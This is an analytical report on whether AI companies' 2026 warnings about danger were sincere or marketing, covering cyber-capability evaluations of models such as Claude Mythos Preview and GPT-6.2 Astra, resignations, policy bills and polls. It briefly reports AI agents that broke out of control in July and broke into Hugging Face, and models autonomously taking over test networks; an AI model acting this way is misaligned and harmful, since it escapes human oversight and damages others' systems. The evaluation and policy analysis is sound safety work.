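Journalists also made the Mythos warning sound worse than it was. The quoted words in the headline of Small (2026), *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’*, came from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doesn't work for Anthropic. The article, published on 10 April, also reported that critics saw the warning as a marketing ploy. Some people who had passed on the warning began to question it too. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose organisation had published an explainer video about Mythos, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been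 overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no shares to sell, was among the first outsiders to test Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute also had Mythos attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

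The network was small and weakly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence. The research group distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. An attacker needs to do both, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

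Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos, but several of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Other comparisons used tests that were too easy to tell the two models apart.

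Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. It found that 21 notable organisations disclosed serious vulnerabilities in May at a level 262% above that of 2025, but older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent the same $100 million running them. The maintainers of curl, a very widely used and heavily checked program, had already run other AI tools on their code. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than earlier tools.

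So Anthropic probably overstated one of the two leaps it claimed. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities weren't just "hype". It also concluded that if everyone had access to them, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

Newer models have since gone much further. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test network with stronger security and no planted way in. The table compares complete takeovers of the two networks.

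| Test network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version would be much harder to misuse. But *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

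The December results show that Anthropic was warning about a real problem that was getting worse quickly, so people were wrong to dismiss AI hacking as a story to sell Claude. But the results are for OpenAI's models, so they can't show what Mythos could have done in April.

### Was the danger good publicity?

The warning about Mythos's hacking skill could have been good publicity whether or not Anthropic exaggerated it. Anthropic attributes that skill to the model's general ability with software, since a model that can understand and change complex code can also find its weak points. Any honest warning about the hacking would therefore also advertise the programming ability, which customers want to buy. The partners in Project Glasswing, some of the largest technology companies in the world, tried the model partly at Anthropic's expense. Its listed price was $25 per million input tokens (pieces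 of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

The restriction also cost Anthropic sales, because for about two months it couldn't sell its best model to everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 June that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing. The timing fits a cynic's explanation that Anthropic became less concerned about the danger when it needed the revenue. It also fits the reply Anthropic could make, that it gave Fable safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

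OpenAI did something similar that summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the company delayed its Astra model in August because the model had reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests. Days later, OpenAI offered vetted security professionals a version of an older model with fewer restrictions on hacking. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A delay of a few weeks hurts a company, but not enough to rule out a publicity motive.

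### Alexander's case for sincerity

On 15 October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the best-known defence of the warnings, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He wrote that it is "clearly false" that the companies warn of extinction to hype their products, to distract people from present harms or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander isn't neutral, since in 2025 he helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which racing to superintelligence can end in human extinction, but his arguments rest on facts that others can check.

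He first says that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. By his account, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

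The exact share depends on how the question is worded. In the previous round, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it. The figures Alexander quotes show that the worry is common among people with no AI company to promote, but they don't show whether academics and company employees are equally worried, because they don't compare the two groups.

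Alexander's other main witnesses are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped invent the methods behind modern AI and began warning about it in 2023. Alexander is wrong to say that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton had worked for Google for ten years. But Hinton left so that he could speak freely, which makes him a better witness than if he had never worked there.

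Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, as though this were a reason to discount his opinion. If it is, Amodei's much larger company is a reason to discount his too. It would be fairer to judge all of them by their arguments, or at least by what they said before they had so much money at stake.

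### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander does this for Amodei, and it is his strongest argument. He points to a 62-page transcript, dated 27 October 2013, in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who were worried about AI discuss strategy. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. According to Alexander, Amodei was already talking about the danger to humanity when he didn't work in technology. OpenAI began two years later and Anthropic in 2021.

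In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety, in a team of two. He worried that organisations would race to build powerful AI and neglect safety, and he hoped to persuade them to cooperate. He made much the same argument in September 2026.

Altman has a similar but shorter record. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in a private email that later came out in court, he told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He was using both the extinction warning and the race argument before he had an AI company to advertise, though within months he was using them to start one.

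The early records show that these leaders didn't invent the danger to sell shares in 2026, but they don't show why a leader repeats an old belief at a particular moment. Someone who has sincerely worried about AI since 2013 could still repeat the warning partly because investors like to hear it.

### Giving up money to speak

Employees who give up money to issue a warning provide another kind of evidence. People can easily say things they don't believe, but someone who gives up $2 million to say something probably does believe it, unless they expect to gain more in some other way.

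Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares. Kokotajlo's refusal is still good evidence of what he believed, because when he refused, he expected to lose the money.

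Jacob Coxon also gave up shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, and told Axios that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". In his resignation post he said that the warning wasn't a marketing stunt. Karpf (2026) replied in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that Coxon would most likely have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. But Alexander thinks the shares were probably worth millions, so a new salary would have to be enormous to make up for them.

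Neither resignation proves what the people who stayed believe. Kokotajlo and Coxon accused their employers of recklessness, so their sacrifices are poor evidence that the employers are sincere. But Coxon said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His opinion deserves some weight because he had worked with them for three years, especially as he had no reason to flatter them.

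Employees who stay can make a great deal of money. The New Republic reports that OpenAI let current and former employees sell up to $30 million of shares each, and that more than 600 of them sold $6.6 billion in total. That averages about $11 million per person. These sales don't show that the employees think the danger is invented, since people who expect a disaster have as much reason to sell as people who want to buy a house.

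### Would the plot be too stupid?

Alexander also argues that if the companies were plotting, the plot would be "incredibly dumb". The anger Curi found in Washington supports this argument, because a company that wanted favours from politicians would be unlikely to frighten their voters and annoy the president's advisers.

The plan would have looked better in 2023, though. When Altman asked the Senate to license powerful AI that May, several senators praised him for it, and one asked whether he was qualified to run the licensing system himself. An executive could reasonably have concluded that warning of danger was good politics. Companies sometimes choose strategies that backfire, and they don't always drop them quickly.

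Alexander's evidence makes a deliberate invention very unlikely. It has much less bearing on what the warnings do to public debate.

### What people said inside OpenAI

Private records are harder to dismiss as advertising, because they aren't meant to impress the public. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors and the public.

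Alexander quotes the article's account of events in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave its executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. One option was for OpenAI to build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and that he kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

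Hedley's presentation is good evidence of sincerity, because it wasn't made to customers or voters and it proposed giving up some of OpenAI's freedom to compete. Brockman's reported reply is evidence that at least one leader cared more about winning. The quoted words may not be exact, since they come from Hedley's memory, years later, of an argument that Hedley lost. But if the account is roughly right, OpenAI's leaders disagreed with each other, so it is slightly confused to ask whether "OpenAI" believed its warnings.

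The *New Yorker* investigation also reports an official's view that a claim Altman made about China was a sales pitch. That is evidence about the warnings of a race, but someone who exaggerates a foreign threat can still sincerely fear extinction. Altman's email to Musk suggests that he did expect others to build AI if he didn't, but the rival he had in mind in 2015 was Google.

### When belief meets business

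Dave Karpf, who distrusts nearly everything the companies propose, still thinks their leaders and researchers are sincere. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, he wrote that the warnings weren't just marketing hype, though they produced more of it. But he thinks the public shouldn't believe something merely because the people building AI believe it.

Karpf attributes their beliefs to a social circle, saying that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, and that its members have talked each other into extreme conclusions. Amodei's 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky, a founder of that community, fits this account as well as it fits Alexander's. But Karpf's account doesn't explain the views of Hinton and Bengio, who reached them after long careers in university research, or those of the hundreds of conference researchers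 who put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Even if Karpf is right about where the beliefs came from, they could still be true.

More importantly, he claims that the leaders will abandon any promise once it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI, for example, said in July 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence, but it broke up the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

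Karpf also says that the industry's leaders don't think governments should regulate them, except perhaps to enforce what the leaders have agreed among themselves. That claim was too strong when he wrote it, because Altman had already asked for government licensing in 2023, and Amodei's later proposals weakened it further.

The leaders may not feel that business tempts them to betray their beliefs. Karpf describes each of them as convinced that humanity's fate depends on his own company building superintelligence first. Anyone who believes that will see a bigger funding round or an earlier release as a way to make the world safer. For such a leader, Brockman's question about how to win is also a question about safety, and he can answer it without feeling insincere. These beliefs should make a company most likely to break a promise when a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic has promised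 to hold off training its next model until January, but in early December that promise was less than a week old.

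## Have the warnings narrowed or widened the public's choices?

Whatever company leaders believe, their warnings may have changed which policies the public can choose from. One way to check is to compare serious AI policy proposals from before 2023 with current ones and trace where the new ones came from.

### Before 2023

The strongest early proposals dealt with particular uses of AI. Campaigners began asking in 2013 for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed outlawing some practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. People could support these measures without believing in superintelligence, and none of the measures would have limited how capable AI could become.

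People who did believe in superintelligence mostly didn't try to slow it down. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who also runs the surveys of AI researchers, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if you fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, you can try to build a safe one first or try to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. She thought the second option was "basic and obvious" enough to deserve at least some consideration (Grace, 2022). Her organisation, AI Impacts (2022), summarised the essay as a reply to "18 or so reasons" for dismissing that option reflexively, several of which were versions of the race argument. So the belief that nobody could stop AI had already narrowed the options for some of the people who feared it most.

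### The proposals since then

The pause letter came out three months after Grace's essay. The table lists the main American proposals since then, except the testing and disclosure laws.

| Proposal | Where it came from | How far it had got by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-month pause in training (March 2023)** | Outside campaigners | No leading company paused |
| **Prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe (October 2025)** | Outside campaigners and scientists | A public statement, which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted in a bill |
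| **Federal data-centre moratorium (March 2026)** | Sanders, quoting company leaders | In a Senate committee |
| **Local limits on data centres** | Residents and environmental groups | Voters backed them in 40 of 41 local contests in November |
| **International tools for pacing (July 2026)** | Employees of AI companies | Some voluntary steps by companies, but no law |
| **Ban on superintelligence and a pause (September 2026)** | Sanders and Greg Casar, after the Hugging Face break-in | In a Senate committee |
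| **US–China talks** | The two governments | A regular dialogue, but no published limits on AI |

Outside campaigners proposed most of these ideas before the companies did. The October 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it was safe and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The requirement for public buy-in, which Amodei's five-part law lacks, would let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe.

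Politicians then quoted the companies' warnings. Sanders began the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) with predictions, mostly about lost jobs, by people such as Amodei, Elon Musk and Hinton. He added that Amodei and Demis Hassabis had said they would support slowing down if others did too. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products, protected workers, kept electricity bills from rising and let affected communities reject a data centre. Sanders also proposed a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without similar laws, to address the objection that other countries would carry on.

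Sanders may have already wanted to restrain large technology companies and used the quotations to strengthen his case. But his bill included Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction alongside electricity costs and union jobs, so the larger danger didn't keep him from raising the other concerns.

By September Sanders wanted to ban artificial superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* is dated 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation and nine days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, so those two warnings can't have prompted the bill. Sanders and Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken out in July. They also said Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't kept old promises to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous. The incident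 probably explains why Sanders moved from data centres to a ban, though the companies' own words made the ban easier to defend.

According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

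*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would cover AGI as well as superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Even people who worry about superintelligence disagreed about the bill. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the two lawmakers but wanted "a more measured approach".

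Lawmakers also responded to the incidents with milder proposals. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, as Common Dreams reported. A separate bipartisan group proposed a "kill switch" bill for advanced AI, which Rep. Lieu's office linked to concerns about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models.

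The petition for pacing came from inside the AI companies, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Axios adds that sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres had campaigned for a slowdown before company founders and chief scientists took it up. The companies' support probably made the idea respectable in Washington. It also changed the request, from the stop that campaigners wanted in 2023 to tools that might one day allow a slowdown.

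Talks with China about AI began before the warnings of 2026. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri argued that race talk reduces international efforts to unenforceable statements of principle. The 2026 talks haven't yet proved him wrong, since the two governments have published no agreement that limits what anyone may build.

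Talk of a race also seems to have removed one option, licensing, for a while. Licensing lost its best-known supporter in the industry in 2025, when Altman cited America's lead and turned against government approval of new models. Company leaders did not ask for anything as strict again until September 2026.

### What voters choose

The range of proposals matters because people's answers depend on which alternatives they hear about. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows this unusually clearly. The institute, a think tank that favours AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. It made them choose between pairs of policies:

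| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory standards or no regulation** | 78% | 8% |
| **Mandatory standards or a ban** | 66% | 21% |
| **A ban or no regulation** | 63% | 17% |
| **A local data-centre ban or data centres with no AI rules** | 57% | 21% |
| **A local data-centre ban or data centres with AI rules** | 38% | 47% |

The ban in the second and third rows would have covered any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Only about a fifth of American voters preferred it to mandatory standards, but nearly two thirds preferred it to no regulation. Whether a poll shows majority support for a ban therefore depends on the alternative it offers. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell by 19 points when the alternative came with rules.

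The wording probably helped the standards option. Voters heard that the standards would prevent AI from helping people make biological weapons or from escaping human control, while "no regulation" would make users solely responsible for illegal activity. The voters also came from online panels that anyone can join, which are less reliable than random samples. But support ranged from 59% to 78% across the AI Policy Institute's eight differently worded questions about federal oversight, so the majority doesn't depend on one favourable wording.

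When the same voters were offered no alternative, 82% agreed that companies should avoid building AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. That sounds close to the October 2025 statement, yet only 21% chose the temporary ban over standards. This is partly because AI "smarter than humans" is further away than AI "more powerful than today's". People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions its drawbacks. Both sides can therefore quote this survey, but the forced choices are the better guide to what voters would accept.

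A survey experiment in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also found that people put safety first. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg showed 14,239 people pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each plan aimed at either safety or innovation, put either government or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. They varied these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices.

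People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The other two features made only about a quarter as much difference. In China the preference for safety was too small to be statistically reliable. The experiment doesn't show how much economic growth people would give up for safety, because the plans didn't include any loss of growth. The plans also weren't about superintelligence, so we can't tell from the results whether people want to limit how capable AI becomes.

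### Leading and slowing down

Americans also say they want their country to lead in AI. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated its importance at least 6 out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND paid for the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

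A year later, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a similar question with answer choices in words instead of numbers, and only 43% said leading was extremely or very important. Another 34% said "somewhat important", for a total of 77%, close to RAND's 72%. The two surveys differ mostly in where the researchers drew the line between caring and not caring. Together they suggest that most Americans want the US to lead in AI but only a minority feel strongly about it.

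When pollsters make them choose, most voters put rules ahead of the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up America's lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In an earlier poll of 2,299 voters, from March 2025, majorities had supported both stricter rules and keeping America's lead. (Another Change Research poll, of 1,741 voters in February 2026, asked how AI would affect their lives and didn't include the trade-off with China.)

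A separate survey found that guardrails on AI were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The survey was for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members want protection from AI companies, so it deserves less weight than the other polls.

People can value a lead in AI and also support a rule that shortens it without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks the United States is a year ahead might be willing to spend three months of that year on safety tests. Others may want to lead in AI that people can trust, or may worry about China without believing that rules at home would help China much. Many don't think the United States is ahead, although President Trump told the UN in September that it was leading "by a lot". Only 12% of the people Pew asked thought the United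 States was more advanced than China, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure.

RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 78% rated monitoring the most capable AI that highly. At least half must therefore have valued both. Asked whom they would trust to run such systems, more people picked "none of the above" than any single institution. Those who did pick one most often chose partnerships between countries or between government and business. People who worried more about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government or private companies.

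So the race argument doesn't automatically turn the public against rules. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early test of whether messages about an arms race change people's minds. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone in the experiment first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short article. One version said America should invest heavily to stay ahead. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and in a third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

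Participants then said whether America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race even if that put it at some disadvantage. On average they weakly agreed with both, and the two answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). The call to stay ahead changed little, and only Musk's warning had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

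This is some evidence that warning people about a race can make them less willing to join one. But Hawking's similar message had no clear effect, so the result may be partly due to chance or to Musk's reputation at the time. Critics of the race narrative most need a comparison with people who were told nothing about a race, but the experiment can't provide one because even its comparison group had read that a race was beginning.

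It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, builds on Zhang and Dafoe's work but compares support for different military uses of AI. A repeat today would have to account for most participants having heard about the race for years.

### Do warnings bring people in or put them off?

People can believe a warning and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages about AI would make Americans act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages, so each person saw each message about three times.

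Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children were nearly as strong and more consistent. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind mental health, inequality and weapons of mass destruction, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method can only rank messages against each other. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages would still have to put one of them last. So the results show that people found other messages more compelling than those about extinction, but not that talk of extinction puts people off. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could noticeably change the theme's result. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme, and better-written messages about extinction might have done better.

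The test also didn't require anyone to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a reason for political action, because they felt it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first and still fail to mobilise anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations, and they want the public to demand rules against catastrophic risks too. They advise talking about jobs and children to achieve this, so they are unlikely to have rigged the test against messages about extinction, though they do argue for one communications strategy over another.

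They explain the poor result partly by saying that people avoid thinking about death. They didn't examine this in the message test, and it doesn't fit very well with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. A simpler explanation is that most people can picture losing a job but don't know what they could do about a superintelligence.

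Polls suggest that the warnings have had a limited effect on how people feel about AI in general. SSRS (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. But Pew had already found 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT and the extinction statement came out within months of each other, and the share was the same after three more years of warnings. The June survey came before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show whether the events of that summer changed public opinion.

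More recently, about two in three Americans told Politico's pollsters that there was at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But the question that reached the ballot was about data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the results to electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and credits Black environmental organisers who had worked on the issue for years. The industry's critics built this movement largely without help from extinction warnings.

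### Who gets to decide?

The data-centre votes are the best recent example of ordinary Americans deciding something about AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that more than half of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Voters in Conneaut and three other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five towns banned all data centres. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory. A town can keep out a building and still have no influence on what the company does in the next county, so these votes settled where AI companies may build but not what.

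National policy on the most capable models has followed public opinion less closely. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Trump's order of 2 June made government testing of new models voluntary. In the AI Policy Institute's survey a week later, voters preferred required to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Lundgren and Tallberg judged that America's approach fitted public preferences less well than any other major power's, even among Americans. That judgment is slightly too harsh, because their American participants had no clear preference between national and international rules.

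Policy is closer to public opinion on state laws. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI, and Congress has so far refused to impose such a ban. States have also passed their own laws on frontier developers. The public therefore seems to have more influence over state policy than federal policy, and the least influence over whether anyone builds superintelligence.

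Polls alone can't show that a government is ignoring its citizens. Voters choose representatives for many reasons, and in a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A politician who defies a majority on an issue that few people vote on usually won't be voted out for it. People may also answer poll questions differently after hearing the arguments.

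A citizens' assembly can deal with that last problem. Organisers choose members by lot, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, where 60 people met over three weekends, but they could only advise. In 2019, citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester helped Britain's data-protection regulator write its guidance on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. The juries had some influence, but the subject was narrow and the regulator kept the final say. The companies also kept the final say in their own exercises in public input.

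Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is an example of a stronger assembly. In 2017 its 99 members, chaired by a judge, recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendation, the government called a referendum, and voters repealed the ban in 2018. An assembly on superintelligence would need a similar route to a decision, such as a promise from Congress to vote on its proposals by a fixed date.

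Without a route like that, a wide debate still leaves people out, because public deliberation requires a chance of affecting the result. People who lose a fair vote have still had their say, and a ban on superintelligence might well lose one. But the ban bill hasn't advanced since the Senate sent it to a committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers and decide which bills get votes.

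The companies' warnings aren't to blame for that delay, since Republicans controlled Congress and many of them opposed much weaker rules. Debate can still be useful without an immediate decision. In less than four years, slowing AI down went from an idea that Grace felt she had to defend at length in an essay to the subject of a Senate bill.

But people can also lose options while they discuss them. In March 2023 a government could still have tried to stop development at the level of GPT-4. The companies have since trained far more capable models, so a vote in January cannot restore that option.

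## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Critics and defenders of the AI companies often draw opposite conclusions from the same event. For example, Dario Amodei called for pacing about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Some people took this for salesmanship, others for honesty at an awkward moment. An event can settle such an argument only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

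This section compares four explanations. Company leaders may warn because they are afraid. They may warn in order to attract money or win favourable rules, and would do so whether or not they were afraid. They may be afraid but let the company's interests bias their view of what the danger requires, perhaps without noticing. Or the warnings may narrow public debate although nobody wants them to. The table lists the evidence a researcher should expect to find if each explanation is true.

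| Evidence | Sincere concern | Deliberate strategy | Concern bent by self-interest | Narrowing nobody intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private statements** | The same fear as in public, from before there was a business | Doubts about the danger, or talk of what the warning will win | The same fear, with reasons why the company must stay ahead | Anything except a plan to limit debate |
| **Timing around fundraising and votes** | Warnings follow new dangers, even when that is bad for business | Warnings cluster before funding rounds and votes | Warnings follow new dangers, but the proposed remedies soften before funding rounds and votes | Options drop out of debate after warnings, whenever they come |
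| **Support for rules that hurt the speaker** | Yes, in private lobbying too | Only in public, or when the rule can't pass | Yes, if rivals suffer at least as much | Possibly strong, but the public still hears of few options |
| **Treatment of independent critics** | Gives them access and publishes what they find | Rewards friendly critics and obstructs the rest | Welcomes technical critics, resists those who ask whether it should build the technology at all | Possibly good, but journalists and legislators still turn to company leaders first |
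| **When a warning becomes costly** | Repeats it and pays the cost | Drops it | Repeats it, but finds reasons to put off acting on it | Little difference, because other people go on repeating it |

The explanation in the last column concerns the audience, so it can be true alongside any of the other three. The other three can also overlap, since one executive may be frightened while a colleague sees an opportunity. A clever strategist would try to look sincere, so behaviour that is easy to fake is poor evidence of sincerity.

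In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic did act against its own commercial interests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic's leaders are evidently willing to risk business over a principle, but that principle concerns surveillance and weapons, so the dispute is only indirect evidence that they fear extinction.

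### A warning before a share sale

A public warning shortly before a share sale is consistent with every explanation, though many people treat it as a sign of cynicism. A frightened chief executive would warn in September 2026 because AI agents had just broken into another company. A cynical one would warn because investors were listening, and one with mixed motives would have both reasons.

The sale raised more than SpaceX's $75 billion listing in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, so it gave Anthropic a strong motive to impress investors whether or not its warning was sincere.

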